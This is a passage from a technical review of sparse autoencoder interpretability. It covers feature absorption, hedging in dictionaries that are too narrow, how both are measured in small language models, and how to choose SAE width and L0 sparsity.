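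The difference between a split and an absorption is therefore partly the number of latents involved. This distinction is reasonable for someone using the dictionary, because it's easy to combine two or three latents into a "starts with L" detector but much harder to find and add hundreds of word latents.

### Cases that the rate misses

The rate probably understates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a token only if the main latents are completely inactive, so it excludes partial absorption. It also requires one dominant replacement latent. If two latents each supply half of the letter's direction, ablating either may have a similar effect, so neither effect would exceed the other by the required margin. They accepted these omissions because they aimed to show that absorption occurs at all.

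The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. The model predicts the letter at the last position of the prompt, and attention moves the information there from the position of "dog" at around layer 18. From then on, changing the activation at "dog" has little effect on the answer, so the measured absorption rate would be close to zero whether or not the SAE had absorption. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but ablation at the original token cannot detect it.

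An SAE can have a low absorption rate even if its main latents are inaccurate, because the test checks only for missed tokens. A latent that fired on every token would have an absorption rate of zero. If 10% of tokens begin with S, this latent would detect them with perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 score of 0.18. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a first letter only if its F1 score exceeds 0.4, which would exclude this one. Without such a requirement, an SAE could appear to reduce absorption merely because its latents are less selective.

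### Absorption in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope, the collection of open SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. They measured absorption in layers 0 to 17, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and found it in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but had no obvious pattern across layers.

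They then trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, whereas they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on both models and also TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in all of the new SAEs. These are too few to show much about which method has less absorption, but they rule out the explanation that absorption occurs only with JumpReLU or only in Gemma.

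The effect of sparsity matches the theory. The effect of width also makes sense, because a wider SAE has room for more latents that each represent a single word, and the latents that absorb a first letter are usually of this kind.

A higher L0 reduces absorption but doesn't steadily improve the letter latents. In layers 0 to 12, the best latent for each letter had its highest average F1 at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50, while in layers 13 to 25 the best range was roughly 50 to 100. Above those ranges, the loss of precision outweighed the gain in recall. The best L0 also differed by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probe's F1 score.

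### A score without ablation

For their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues revised the test to cover all layers and to include cases the original rate misses. They had found by manual inspection that main latents often fire weakly instead of switching off, and that several other latents often share the missing part of the feature. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved one or both of these patterns.

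They replaced ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe direction. Let $p$ be the probe direction, scaled to length one. A latent with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot p$. Call the total from the main latents $M$ and the total from the absorbing latents $A$. If the probe classifies a token correctly and $M$ is less than the activation's own component along $p$, the token's absorption score is

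$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

Other tokens score zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe gets right.

Suppose the activation's component along the probe direction is 10, of which the main latent supplies 4 and two other latents supply 3 and 2. The absorption score is (3 + 2)/(4 + 3 + 2) = 5/9, or about 0.56. Under the original test, this would not count as absorption because the main latent is active. For "short", the main latent supplies nothing, so the score would be 1.

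The procedure lets users set a minimum cosine similarity for absorbing latents, a minimum share they must supply, and a maximum number of them. Karvonen and colleagues list settings of −1, 0 and the full width of the SAE, which effectively turn off all three limits. Every active latent outside the main group then counts as absorbing if it has even a slight positive component along the probe direction.

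With these settings, chance overlap can produce a considerable score. Suppose the main latent contributes 6 along the probe direction, and 50 unrelated latents each fire at 5 in random directions. About half of the unrelated latents will have positive components along the probe direction, which add up to about 2. The negative components roughly cancel these in the reconstruction, but the score counts only the positive ones. Even with no absorption, such a token would score about 0.25 whenever the activation's component along the probe direction slightly exceeded 6. Actual latents don't point in random directions, so the effect in trained SAEs may be quite different in size.

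Comparing scores between SAEs is safer than relying on absolute scores. Karvonen and colleagues find less absorption at higher L0. Chance overlap would tend to raise the score as more latents become active, so it cannot explain this trend and may even make it look weaker than it is. There is also no obvious reason for chance overlap to grow with width at fixed L0.

Dropping ablation also makes the objection about probes harder to answer. A high score shows that latents other than the main ones supply much of the probe direction, but it doesn't show that the model uses this direction. In late layers, a probe may still read the letter at "dog" after the model has copied it elsewhere. The score is still relevant to whether an inactive "starts with D" latent means that the letter is absent from the activation, but it is weaker evidence about how the model arrives at its answer.

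Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption increased with width for every training method, though only slightly for nested SAEs. They found the same trend in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma Scope SAEs included some on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the original test cannot be used. Their plots show one minus the absorption score, so a higher value means less absorption.

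The patterns differed substantially on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model represents concepts such as spelling less robustly. The test depends on a reliable probe, so its results mean little for a model that barely represents first letters.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, applied the benchmark to a version of Gemma-2-2B in which they set half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers to zero. An SAE trained on the original model and one trained on the compressed model had comparable absorption scores, so in this case training a new SAE on the altered model changed absorption little.

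### Beyond spelling

The absorption rate for first letters may be a poor estimate of the rate for other concepts, such as legal topics or emotions. First letters are unusual because they divide the whole vocabulary into 26 groups, each with many strict children, and common words often have latents of their own. The prompts also make spelling more relevant than it usually is in ordinary text. Many other concepts have fewer children or looser relations with them, and the toy experiments showed that absorption becomes partial when a child sometimes occurs without its parent.

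It is easier to generalize about whether absorption occurs than about how often. The proof doesn't depend on spelling, so it applies equally to "pig" and "mammal". The first-letter experiments show that training on real activations can produce the absorption the proof predicts, in a case where we can verify the labels.

Extending the test to other concepts requires similar labels for them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* suggests one way to reduce the dependence on probes. It treats a concept as the set of examples to which the concept applies, and compares that set with the inputs on which a latent fires. Its experiments with trained SAEs use ten classes of images and the star ratings of Yelp reviews. To test for absorption, one could collect the labelled examples that a general latent misses and look for specific latents that fire on them.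 This would identify candidates without assuming a direction for the concept. Showing that a candidate has absorbed the concept, rather than merely firing on the same inputs, would still require a probe or an intervention on the model.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the benchmark's method to families of concepts as well as first letters, using SAEs trained on GPT-2. It allows at most three absorbing latents per token and requires each to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, only about one random direction in 350 would meet that cutoff, so it removes most chance overlap. It could also exclude genuine absorbing latents, since many in Gemma-2-2B had similarities between 0.05 and 0.1. Absorption scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match.

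The language models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and this 2026 paper uses GPT-2, released in 2019. Hierarchies among features are not specific to older models, so absorption probably affects SAEs trained on newer ones too, but these experiments don't measure how often.

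## Why a narrow dictionary mixes correlated features

A narrower SAE has less absorption, but it has too few latents for all of the network's features. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues show that training mixes the features that have no latent into the latents of features they correlate with, whereas ideally the SAE would ignore them.

### One latent for two features

The simplest toy model has two orthogonal features and an SAE with a single latent. The parent feature, $f_1$, occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the child, $f_2$, on another 5%. The child never occurs without the parent. An SAE with two latents would learn absorption from these data. When the SAE had only one latent, that latent pointed mostly along the parent but partly along the child. In both the encoder and the decoder, its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity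 with the parent.

Chanin and colleagues found this ratio by training. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, gives nearly the same ratio by hand. It assumes a tied latent, whose encoder and decoder directions are the same unit vector $\ell$, and it leaves out the constant offsets and the sparsity penalty. The output is then $(\ell \cdot a)\,\ell$, and the squared error on an input $a$ is $\lVert a \rVert^2 - (\ell \cdot a)^2$. Averaged over inputs, the error is

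$$0.30 - \ell^\top M \ell, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.30 is the average squared length of an input. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is the probability that one of the two features is present, and each off-diagonal entry is the probability that both are present.

A faithful latent has $\ell = f_1$, which gives an error of 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.050. The error is smallest when $\ell$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, which maximizes $\ell^\top M \ell$. This eigenvector is proportional to $f_1 + 0.236 f_2$ and has an eigenvalue of 0.262, so the error falls to 0.30 − 0.262 = 0.038. The best latent therefore includes the child at about 0.24 of the parent's weight, close to the reported quarter.

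| Input | Share of inputs | Error of the faithful latent | Error of the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.053 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.553 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent adds some of the child direction even when the child is absent. This causes a small error on 20% of inputs, but it nearly halves a large error on the 5% where the child is present. This resembles hedging a bet, where one accepts a small, likely loss to limit a large, unlikely one.

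Mixing lowers the loss here only because the loss squares the errors. If the loss were the length of the error vector, the faithful latent would still score 0.050, but the mixed latent would score about 0.083. Under a squared loss, some mixing always lowers the loss. Rotating the faithful latent towards the child by a small angle $\varepsilon$ raises the squared error by about $\varepsilon^2$ when the parent fires alone, but lowers it by about $2\varepsilon$ when both fire. For a small enough angle, the reduction outweighs the increase however rare the child is.

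How far the rotation should go depends on how often the two features occur together. If the parent occurs alone $r$ times for each time it occurs with the child, then the same calculation gives the child's weight relative to the parent's as

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{r^2 + 4} - r}{2}.$$

In the toy model $r$ is 4. If the child were present on only 1% of the parent's inputs, $r$ would be 99 and the child's weight about 0.01. A hundred such children, no two of which occur together, would tilt the latent away from the parent by about 6 degrees in total. If the child were present on three quarters of the parent's inputs, its weight would be 0.85, and the latent would represent the pair almost as much as the parent. The mixing is therefore serious when a missing feature often occurs with the one that has a latent, though any single rare feature adds only a little.

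A parent's latent that includes some of a child still fires on the right inputs, because the child never occurs without the parent, so its precision and recall can be perfect. The mixing changes how strongly the latent fires (0.97 on the parent alone and 1.20 on both, in this example) and what it adds to the reconstruction. Steering a language model by adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations would also add some of the child.

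### Correlations without a hierarchy

The bias-free calculation is misleading when the features can occur separately. Suppose the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the second feature occurs independently on 20%. They still coincide on 5% of inputs, so the calculation would give the second feature a weight of 0.62, even though the presence of one feature doesn't change the probability of the other.

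An ordinary SAE avoids this mistake because its decoder has a constant offset, the decoder bias. When Chanin and colleagues trained a single latent on these independent features, it matched the first feature exactly, and the decoder bias contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, which is the probability that the second feature is active. The constant guess with the lowest squared error is the average, so adding 0.2 of the second feature to every reconstruction reduces the mean squared error for that feature from 0.20 to 0.16. The bias therefore adds a constant amount of the second feature, even though the amount in the activations varies. Chanin and colleagues describe the bias as a latent that is always on, which makes every other feature its child.

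With the bias included, the direction of the mixing depends on how often feature 2 occurs with and without feature 1. Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength exactly when feature 1 is present. When the latent is off, the bias supplies the whole reconstruction, so the bias should contain feature 2 at the rate at which feature 2 occurs without feature 1. When the latent is on, the bias and decoder together should match the rate at which feature 2 occurs with feature 1, so the decoder has to supply the difference between the two rates.

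| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Difference | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Some of feature 2, even with a higher L1 penalty |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some of feature 2 at an L1 coefficient of 0.001, none at 0.1 |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | A negative amount of feature 2, even with a higher L1 penalty |

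The rule is approximate, because a real latent can fire more strongly on some inputs than on others, but it gives the correct sign in every case that Chanin and colleagues trained.

They explain the effect of the L1 penalty by how often the latent fires. If feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, an encoder that includes some of it makes the latent fire on those inputs too, which increases the penalty. If the correlation is weak enough, a strong enough penalty then favors an encoder that ignores feature 2. A strict child never occurs without its parent, so including it adds no such inputs. For an anti-correlated feature, the encoder has a negative component, which can only make the latent fire less. Raising the penalty therefore does not remove the mixing in either of these two cases.

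This explains the encoder better than the decoder. A latent that fires only when feature 1 is present could still reduce the error by including about 0.1 of feature 2 in its decoder, with little change to the penalty. Yet Chanin and colleagues report that both directions were correct at the higher coefficient. This result may depend on details of the training, so it is only weak evidence that sparsity penalties remove positive mixing in general.

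Negative mixing produces odd-looking latents. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong*, the latent for "French poetry" may contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" if the two rarely occur together. Most pairs of specific topics are anti-correlated in this way, so a latent could include small negative amounts of many unrelated features.

### Reconstruction loss, sparsity and missing latents

To find out which part of the loss causes hedging, Chanin and colleagues calculated the expected loss of a tied latent at every mixture of parent and child, with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1. They did this for a parent that occurs alone three times as often as with the child, and for one with the reverse ratio. In all four cases, the loss had a single minimum at a mixture of the two features. Since a coefficient of 0 removes the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction loss alone is enough to produce the mixing.

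The reconstruction loss does not cause this mixing when every feature can have its own latent. Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively correlated and anti-correlated experiments with two latents, using the low coefficient of 0.001 at which the single latent had mixed the positively correlated features. Each SAE recovered both features perfectly.

Hedging therefore requires a reconstruction loss and a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, and a sparsity penalty sometimes reduces it. Sparsity causes absorption but not hedging, although it is commonly said to cause both. In their survey, Shi and colleagues also attribute hedging to the reconstruction term, but they are summarizing the same paper rather than reporting a separate test.

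A sparsity constraint can also cause a similar kind of mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* and *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* treat the mixing that occurs when L0 is too low as a form of hedging. However, correcting L0 does not make up for missing latents. *Sparse but Wrong* describes an SAE with 25 latents trained on data with 50 features. Its latents still contained some of the rarer features even when its L0 was 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent.

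| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity constraint | Reconstruction loss, when a correlated feature has no latent |
| Effect of greater width | Increases | Decreases |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Change in about the same way |
| Required relation | Parent and child | Any correlation, positive or negative |

For a parent and child feature, adding the missing latent replaces hedging with absorption. The parent's encoder includes a positive amount of the child when there is one latent, and a negative amount when there are two. Chanin and colleagues propose balanced nested SAEs based on the idea that these amounts could cancel somewhere between the two cases. For features that are correlated but aren't parent and child, adding the second latent removed the mixing in the toy model without introducing absorption.

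The mixing is an error only if the network represents the two features separately. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can itself merge correlated features. If it uses a single direction for a parent and a frequent child, a latent with that direction describes the network correctly, even though a person would distinguish the two properties. This problem doesn't arise in the toy models, because Chanin and colleagues chose the feature directions. In a language model, we can't tell from the SAE's reconstruction alone whether the SAE or the network merged the features.

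### Measuring hedging by adding latents

We cannot compare a language model's latents with its true features, but the toy experiments suggest an indirect test. If a latent contains part of a missing feature, then giving that feature its own latent should remove the part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call hedging degree:

1. Train an SAE with $L$ latents, and make a second copy of it.
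2. Add 64 latents with random directions to the second copy.
3. Continue training both copies on the same text, so that the only difference between them is the added latents.
4. For each of the original $L$ latents, subtract its decoder direction in the unextended copy from its decoder direction in the extended one. Call the difference $\delta_i$.
5. Measure how much of $\delta_i$ lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and subtract how much lies in the space spanned by 64 random directions.
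6. Average the result over the original latents.

In symbols,

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{rand}}$ project a vector onto the two spaces. All decoder directions have length one.

To get a sense of the scale, suppose the toy latent from earlier is one of the original latents in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. It first points along $f_1 + 0.236 f_2$, then moves to $f_1$ when one of the added latents comes to represent $f_2$. The change has a length of 0.23, nearly all of it along the new direction. A space spanned by 64 random directions captures about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or a sixth, of a vector's length, which is 0.04 here. Subtracting this from 0.23 gives about 0.19, which is what this latent would contribute to the average.

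The measure uses decoders because absorption leaves the decoder of the parent's latent unchanged, so Chanin and colleagues argue that any change in existing decoders must come from hedging. Absorption can still affect the score through the new latent. If the child's new decoder points halfway between $f_2$ and $f_1$, as it does under full absorption, the old latent's change aligns less with it, and the contribution drops from 0.19 to about 0.1. The measure would then understate how much of the child the old latent had contained.

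The projection's length also has no sign, so a latent that loses part of a new direction counts the same as one that gains some of it. Only the loss fits the usual explanation, in which a positively correlated feature moves to its own latent.

### Hedging degree in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 250 million tokens, then trained extended and unextended copies for another 250 million. Hedging degree was far higher in the narrower SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero in any SAE.

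The toy models predict this fall. A wider SAE leaves fewer features without a latent, and those it leaves out are probably rarer. But the measure would also tend to fall with width because it always adds 64 latents and then averages over all the original ones. Suppose each new latent takes over a feature that had been mixed into ten existing latents. At most 640 existing latents would change, which could be every latent in an SAE with 128 but under 1% of those in an SAE with 65,536. The average would be much lower in the wide SAE even if each of its latents contained just as much of other features. So the trend supports the theory, but we can't tell from its steepness how quickly extra width removes hedging.

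The small positive scores of the widest SAEs are also hard to interpret. Random directions spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, whereas activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. New latents will tend to point along those directions, and existing latents may drift along them for reasons unrelated to hedging. That drift would overlap more with the new latents than with random directions, making the score positive without any hedging. A stricter baseline would use 64 trained latents from an unrelated SAE. The best reason to expect some hedging at 65,536 latents is still theoretical. A language model probably has more features than that, and nearly all of them are correlated with others.

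Hedging degree changed little across layers. In BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 between about 5 and 200, the lowest L0 values seemed to increase hedging, but by much less than a narrow width did.

BatchTopK SAEs appeared to have more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the penalty may discourage positive mixing, as in their toy model. The difference could also come from the learning rate, which was 0.0003 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 0.00007 for the L1 SAEs. A higher learning rate can make the two copies of an SAE drift further apart during the second half of training, which would increase $\delta_i$. Without matched learning rates, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the penalty.

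### A latent for stylesheets

One example shows what these averages might consist of. Chanin and colleagues continued training an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents, both with and without one added latent. The new latent fired on references in HTML code to CSS files, the stylesheets that control a web page's appearance. They then looked for the existing latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction.

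It was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that states how a linked file relates to the page. The attribute is mostly used for stylesheets, but it can also introduce other files, such as icons or manifests. "CSS file" is therefore roughly a common child of "linked file". Before the addition, the SAE seems to have represented links with a latent that included some of the stylesheet direction. The new latent took over at least part of that direction.

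Chanin and colleagues chose latent 3094 because its decoder had changed the most, and only then looked at what it fired on. If the change had been noise, the latent probably would not have concerned HTML links. This makes the example more convincing than if they had searched for a related pair first. However, it is still one pair, and the labels come from the inputs on which each latent fires most strongly. No one has shown that Gemma-2-2B itself represents stylesheets and links with separate directions.

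### Missing features that stay missing

Hedging degree can detect a mixed-in feature only if one of the added latents comes to represent it. If an SAE lacks 100,000 features and gains 64 latents, most of the missing features remain missing. Any parts of them in the old latents stay in both copies of the SAE and cancel when we subtract one decoder from the other. The 64 features that gain latents are unlikely to be typical of the rest, since training favors those that reduce the loss most. A low score therefore means only that the added latents removed little from the existing ones.

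Adding more latents would reveal more features but weaken the comparison with the random baseline. In an SAE with 8,192 latents, hedging degree rose with the number of added latents up to about 250. With 2,304 random directions, the baseline would span the entire space and capture every change completely, so the score could not exceed zero. Chanin and colleagues chose 64 as a compromise between averaging out the peculiarities of individual latents and keeping the number small relative to the number of dimensions. Scores from experiments with different numbers of added latents are not comparable.

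The score might also be high without any hedging. As in the example with two Gaussian clouds, an added latent might represent an arbitrary subset of an existing latent's inputs only because doing so lowers the loss. If the existing latent's decoder then moved away from that subset, the change would count as hedging, even though no separate feature had been mixed in.

Calculating an SAE's hedging degree also requires further training, so it cannot be done from the weights alone. Chanin and colleagues list this extra training as a limitation because of the compute it takes.

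*HiPACE* uses a score for hedging that needs no training, 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, the median cosine similarity was 0.94 for the latents that most often fired most strongly on 50 families of related words. *HiPACE* concludes that hedging did not explain an unexpected correlation in its results. But hedging changes the encoder and decoder in about the same way, so a low score does not rule it out. For example, the tied latent in the first calculation has identical encoder and decoder directions, so it would score zero even though it contains a quarter of the child. A difference between the two directions is a better sign of absorption than of hedging.

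*Sparse but Wrong* proposes another score that uses only the decoder, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents. Latents that share parts of the same features should be more similar. In the SAE with 25 latents for 50 features, the score was lowest near the appropriate L0 of 7.6, where the latents were cleanest but still contained some of the missing features. The score can help choose an L0 for a given width, but its minimum does not mean the SAE is wide enough to avoid hedging.

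## Choosing width and sparsity

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its width and its L0. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, so Chanin and colleagues warn that narrowing it to reduce absorption will increase hedging. Absorption also falls as L0 rises, so a wide SAE with a well-chosen L0 might seem to avoid both errors.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE whose L0 is below that value learns the wrong directions even if it has a latent for every feature. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between simpler descriptions at a lower L0 and better reconstruction at a higher one.

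### Five features and a budget of 1.8

Their smallest toy model has five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its limit is an average over a batch. They started this SAE at the correct solution, so a bad starting point could not explain any errors, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of the first feature was negative.

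There was no mixing without correlation. Mixing increased with a stronger correlation, whether positive or negative, and with a lower L0. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

### Why a latent for every feature is not enough

A latent can reduce reconstruction error only on inputs where it can fire within the sparsity budget. Suppose two features each occur alone on 20% of inputs and together on another 20%. The SAE has a latent for each feature, but only one latent can be active per input. A faithful dictionary then has a squared error of 1 whenever both features are present, which averages to 0.20 over all inputs.

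Now the first latent stays faithful, and the second handles every input that contains feature 2. Half of those inputs also contain feature 1, and the second latent has to reconstruct both features by itself. This is the same problem as in an SAE with only one latent, and the formula for that case, with $r = 1$, gives feature 1 a weight of 0.62 relative to feature 2 in the second latent. The average error falls from 0.20 to 0.076.

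This qualifies the claim that sparsity does not cause hedging. The mixed latent gives lower reconstruction loss here too, but only because the sparsity budget prevents the faithful pair from firing together. With a budget of two, the faithful dictionary would reconstruct every input exactly. Mixing can therefore arise from having too few latents in the dictionary, even without a sparsity constraint, or from a sparsity constraint that allows too few active latents per input.

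The second kind of mixing can also look like absorption. The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model with 20 features, of which five are active on average. One feature makes all the others more likely. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed this common feature into every other latent, which reduced the need for a separate latent. A test that checks whether the main latent is inactive while other latents carry its direction could count this as absorption, even though each of the other features can occur without the common one.

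### A gap between the proof and the experiments

*Sparse but Wrong* gives a general proof that a faithful TopK dictionary is not a local minimum when the budget is too small, but the proof does not fully explain these experiments. It leaves out the constant offsets and requires only that two features sometimes occur together. It therefore predicts mixing between uncorrelated features, whereas the trained SAEs showed none. *Sparse but Wrong* also states, after the proof, that anti-correlation reverses the sign of the mixing. But the quantity that sets the sign is an average of products of positive strengths, which cannot be negative.

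The decoder bias probably accounts for the difference. BatchTopK drops the weakest activations in a batch, and the bias can make up for the average amount of a feature lost this way. If features 1 and 2 are positively correlated, the SAE drops feature 1 more often when feature 2 is present, so adding some of feature 1 to the second latent lowers the error. By the same reasoning, subtracting some lowers the error if the features are anti-correlated, and neither change helps if they are independent.

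Ordinary TopK may behave differently, because it limits the number of active latents on each input separately. If the five features were independent, about 32% of inputs would contain at least three of them, so a limit of two latents would be too small for those inputs even though the average input contains two features. A feature's latent would then be dropped more often when other features were present, which could favor latents that mix features even when the features are uncorrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK but did not test it separately.

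### Too large a budget

Their larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 active per input. They trained SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

| L0 of the SAE | Learned latents |
|---|---|
| 5 | All contain parts of other features, and those for frequent features are the worst affected |
| 11 | Each matches one feature |
| 18 | Many are correct, but others mix features |

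An L0 of 18 causes errors for a different reason. The SAE can activate more latents than it needs, so many dictionaries can reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and the loss does not favor the correct one. For example, suppose one latent adds $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and another adds $f_2$. The SAE can reconstruct $f_1$ by activating the first latent at 1 and the second at $\delta$, which cancels the $-\delta f_2$ term. This works for any positive $\delta$, but it uses two latents for one feature. At the correct L0, the SAE could not activate the extra latent on so many inputs.

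In the model with 20 features, setting L0 to 6 instead of 5 made some latents slightly wrong, and setting it to 8 made most badly wrong. No systematic mixing of the common feature appeared at either value. Latents for rare features were worst when L0 was too high, and latents for frequent features were worst when it was too low.

The explanation applies less directly to language models, where SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly and an additional active latent usually reduces the error a little, so the extra budget still has some use. The extra latents may still fire on inputs where their features are absent, but the toy models don't show how much this matters.

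### Why reconstruction curves can mislead

Researchers commonly compare training methods by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the method that reconstructs best at each L0. The toy model with 50 features shows how this can go wrong, because we know its correct dictionary and can include it in the comparison.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions were exactly the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the SAE with the true features, even though their latents bore little resemblance to those features. A training method that always found the true features would therefore produce worse reconstructions than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11.

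Using the correct L0 would remove this particular bias, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good latents in other cases either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares training methods on synthetic data with known features. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to fit what remains unexplained, had the best reconstruction, while nested SAEs scored highest on latent quality.

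### Estimating L0 for a language model

We cannot count the active features in a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes choosing L0 from the decoder. An early version of the paper mainly used how strongly decoder directions project onto arbitrary inputs. The latest version relies on $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If two latents represent orthogonal features but each also contains a share $\gamma$ of the same third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to $\gamma^2$. The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and choose the L0 with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap by placing them in 40 dimensions.

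The score is poor at detecting small amounts of mixing. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, random pairs of directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent contained a 0.2 share of one common feature, each pair's similarity would rise by 0.04, which is easy to see. A 0.1 share would add only 0.01, much of which would be hidden by random variation.

A low score also doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct. A network may place related features at a small angle, and a faithful dictionary would then have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that forced them apart. Absorption also raises the score, because the decoders of two children that have fully absorbed the same parent have a similarity of 0.5. A fall in $c_{\text{dec}}$ at higher L0 could therefore partly reflect less absorption.

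Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with k-sparse probing performance on more than 100 classification tasks. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that L0. The score had a clear minimum for Llama, but for Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0 values that included its minimum.

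On layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Above these values, both $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing performance got worse more slowly for JumpReLU. In the toy model, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalty weights.

Most SAEs in use have an L0 well below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider right for layer 12 of Gemma. They looked up the SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, and in SAELens, a software library for training them, and found that most had an L0 below 100. The SAE whose "starts with S" latent misses "short" has an L0 of 59.

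That comparison is rough because the estimate comes from a few layers of two small models at one width, while the listed SAEs cover many models and widths. The right L0 also depends on what one measures. The first-letter latents in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B had their best F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50. Probing layer 12 with 16 latents works best at a higher L0, perhaps because other latents can compensate when one fires falsely.

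Although the paper claims there is a "correct" L0, its latest version describes $c_{\text{dec}}$ as more reliable for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for locating an optimum, and recommends using it alongside other tests. Adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$ worked well in the paper's toy models but required a lot of tuning on language models.

### A cost of raising L0

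Erring toward a high L0 seems safer if a low L0 damages every latent while a high one leaves many intact. However, raising L0 can make rare latents less reliable.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 at three widths and three values of $k$ in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They measured sensitivity, the chance that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 59.1% at $k = 64$ and 49.7% at $k = 128$. Quadrupling the width from 3,072 to 12,288 hardly changed this average.

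When $k$ is large, more latents have almost the same score near the cutoff. The last latent selected scored less than 0.01 above the first one rejected on 10% of inputs at $k = 32$ and on 54% at $k = 128$. A small change in wording can then swap the two. Reconstruction improved with $k$, so a reconstruction curve would not have shown this instability.

Sensitivity doesn't measure mixing. A latent that detects a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. Also, the rare latents at $k = 128$ are not the same latents as those at $k = 32$, and we don't know whether 128 is above or below the correct L0 for these SAEs. The result still matters to anyone who treats an inactive latent as evidence, because a larger $k$ can reduce absorption but make some latents switch off for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the text.

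### Whether a network has one true L0

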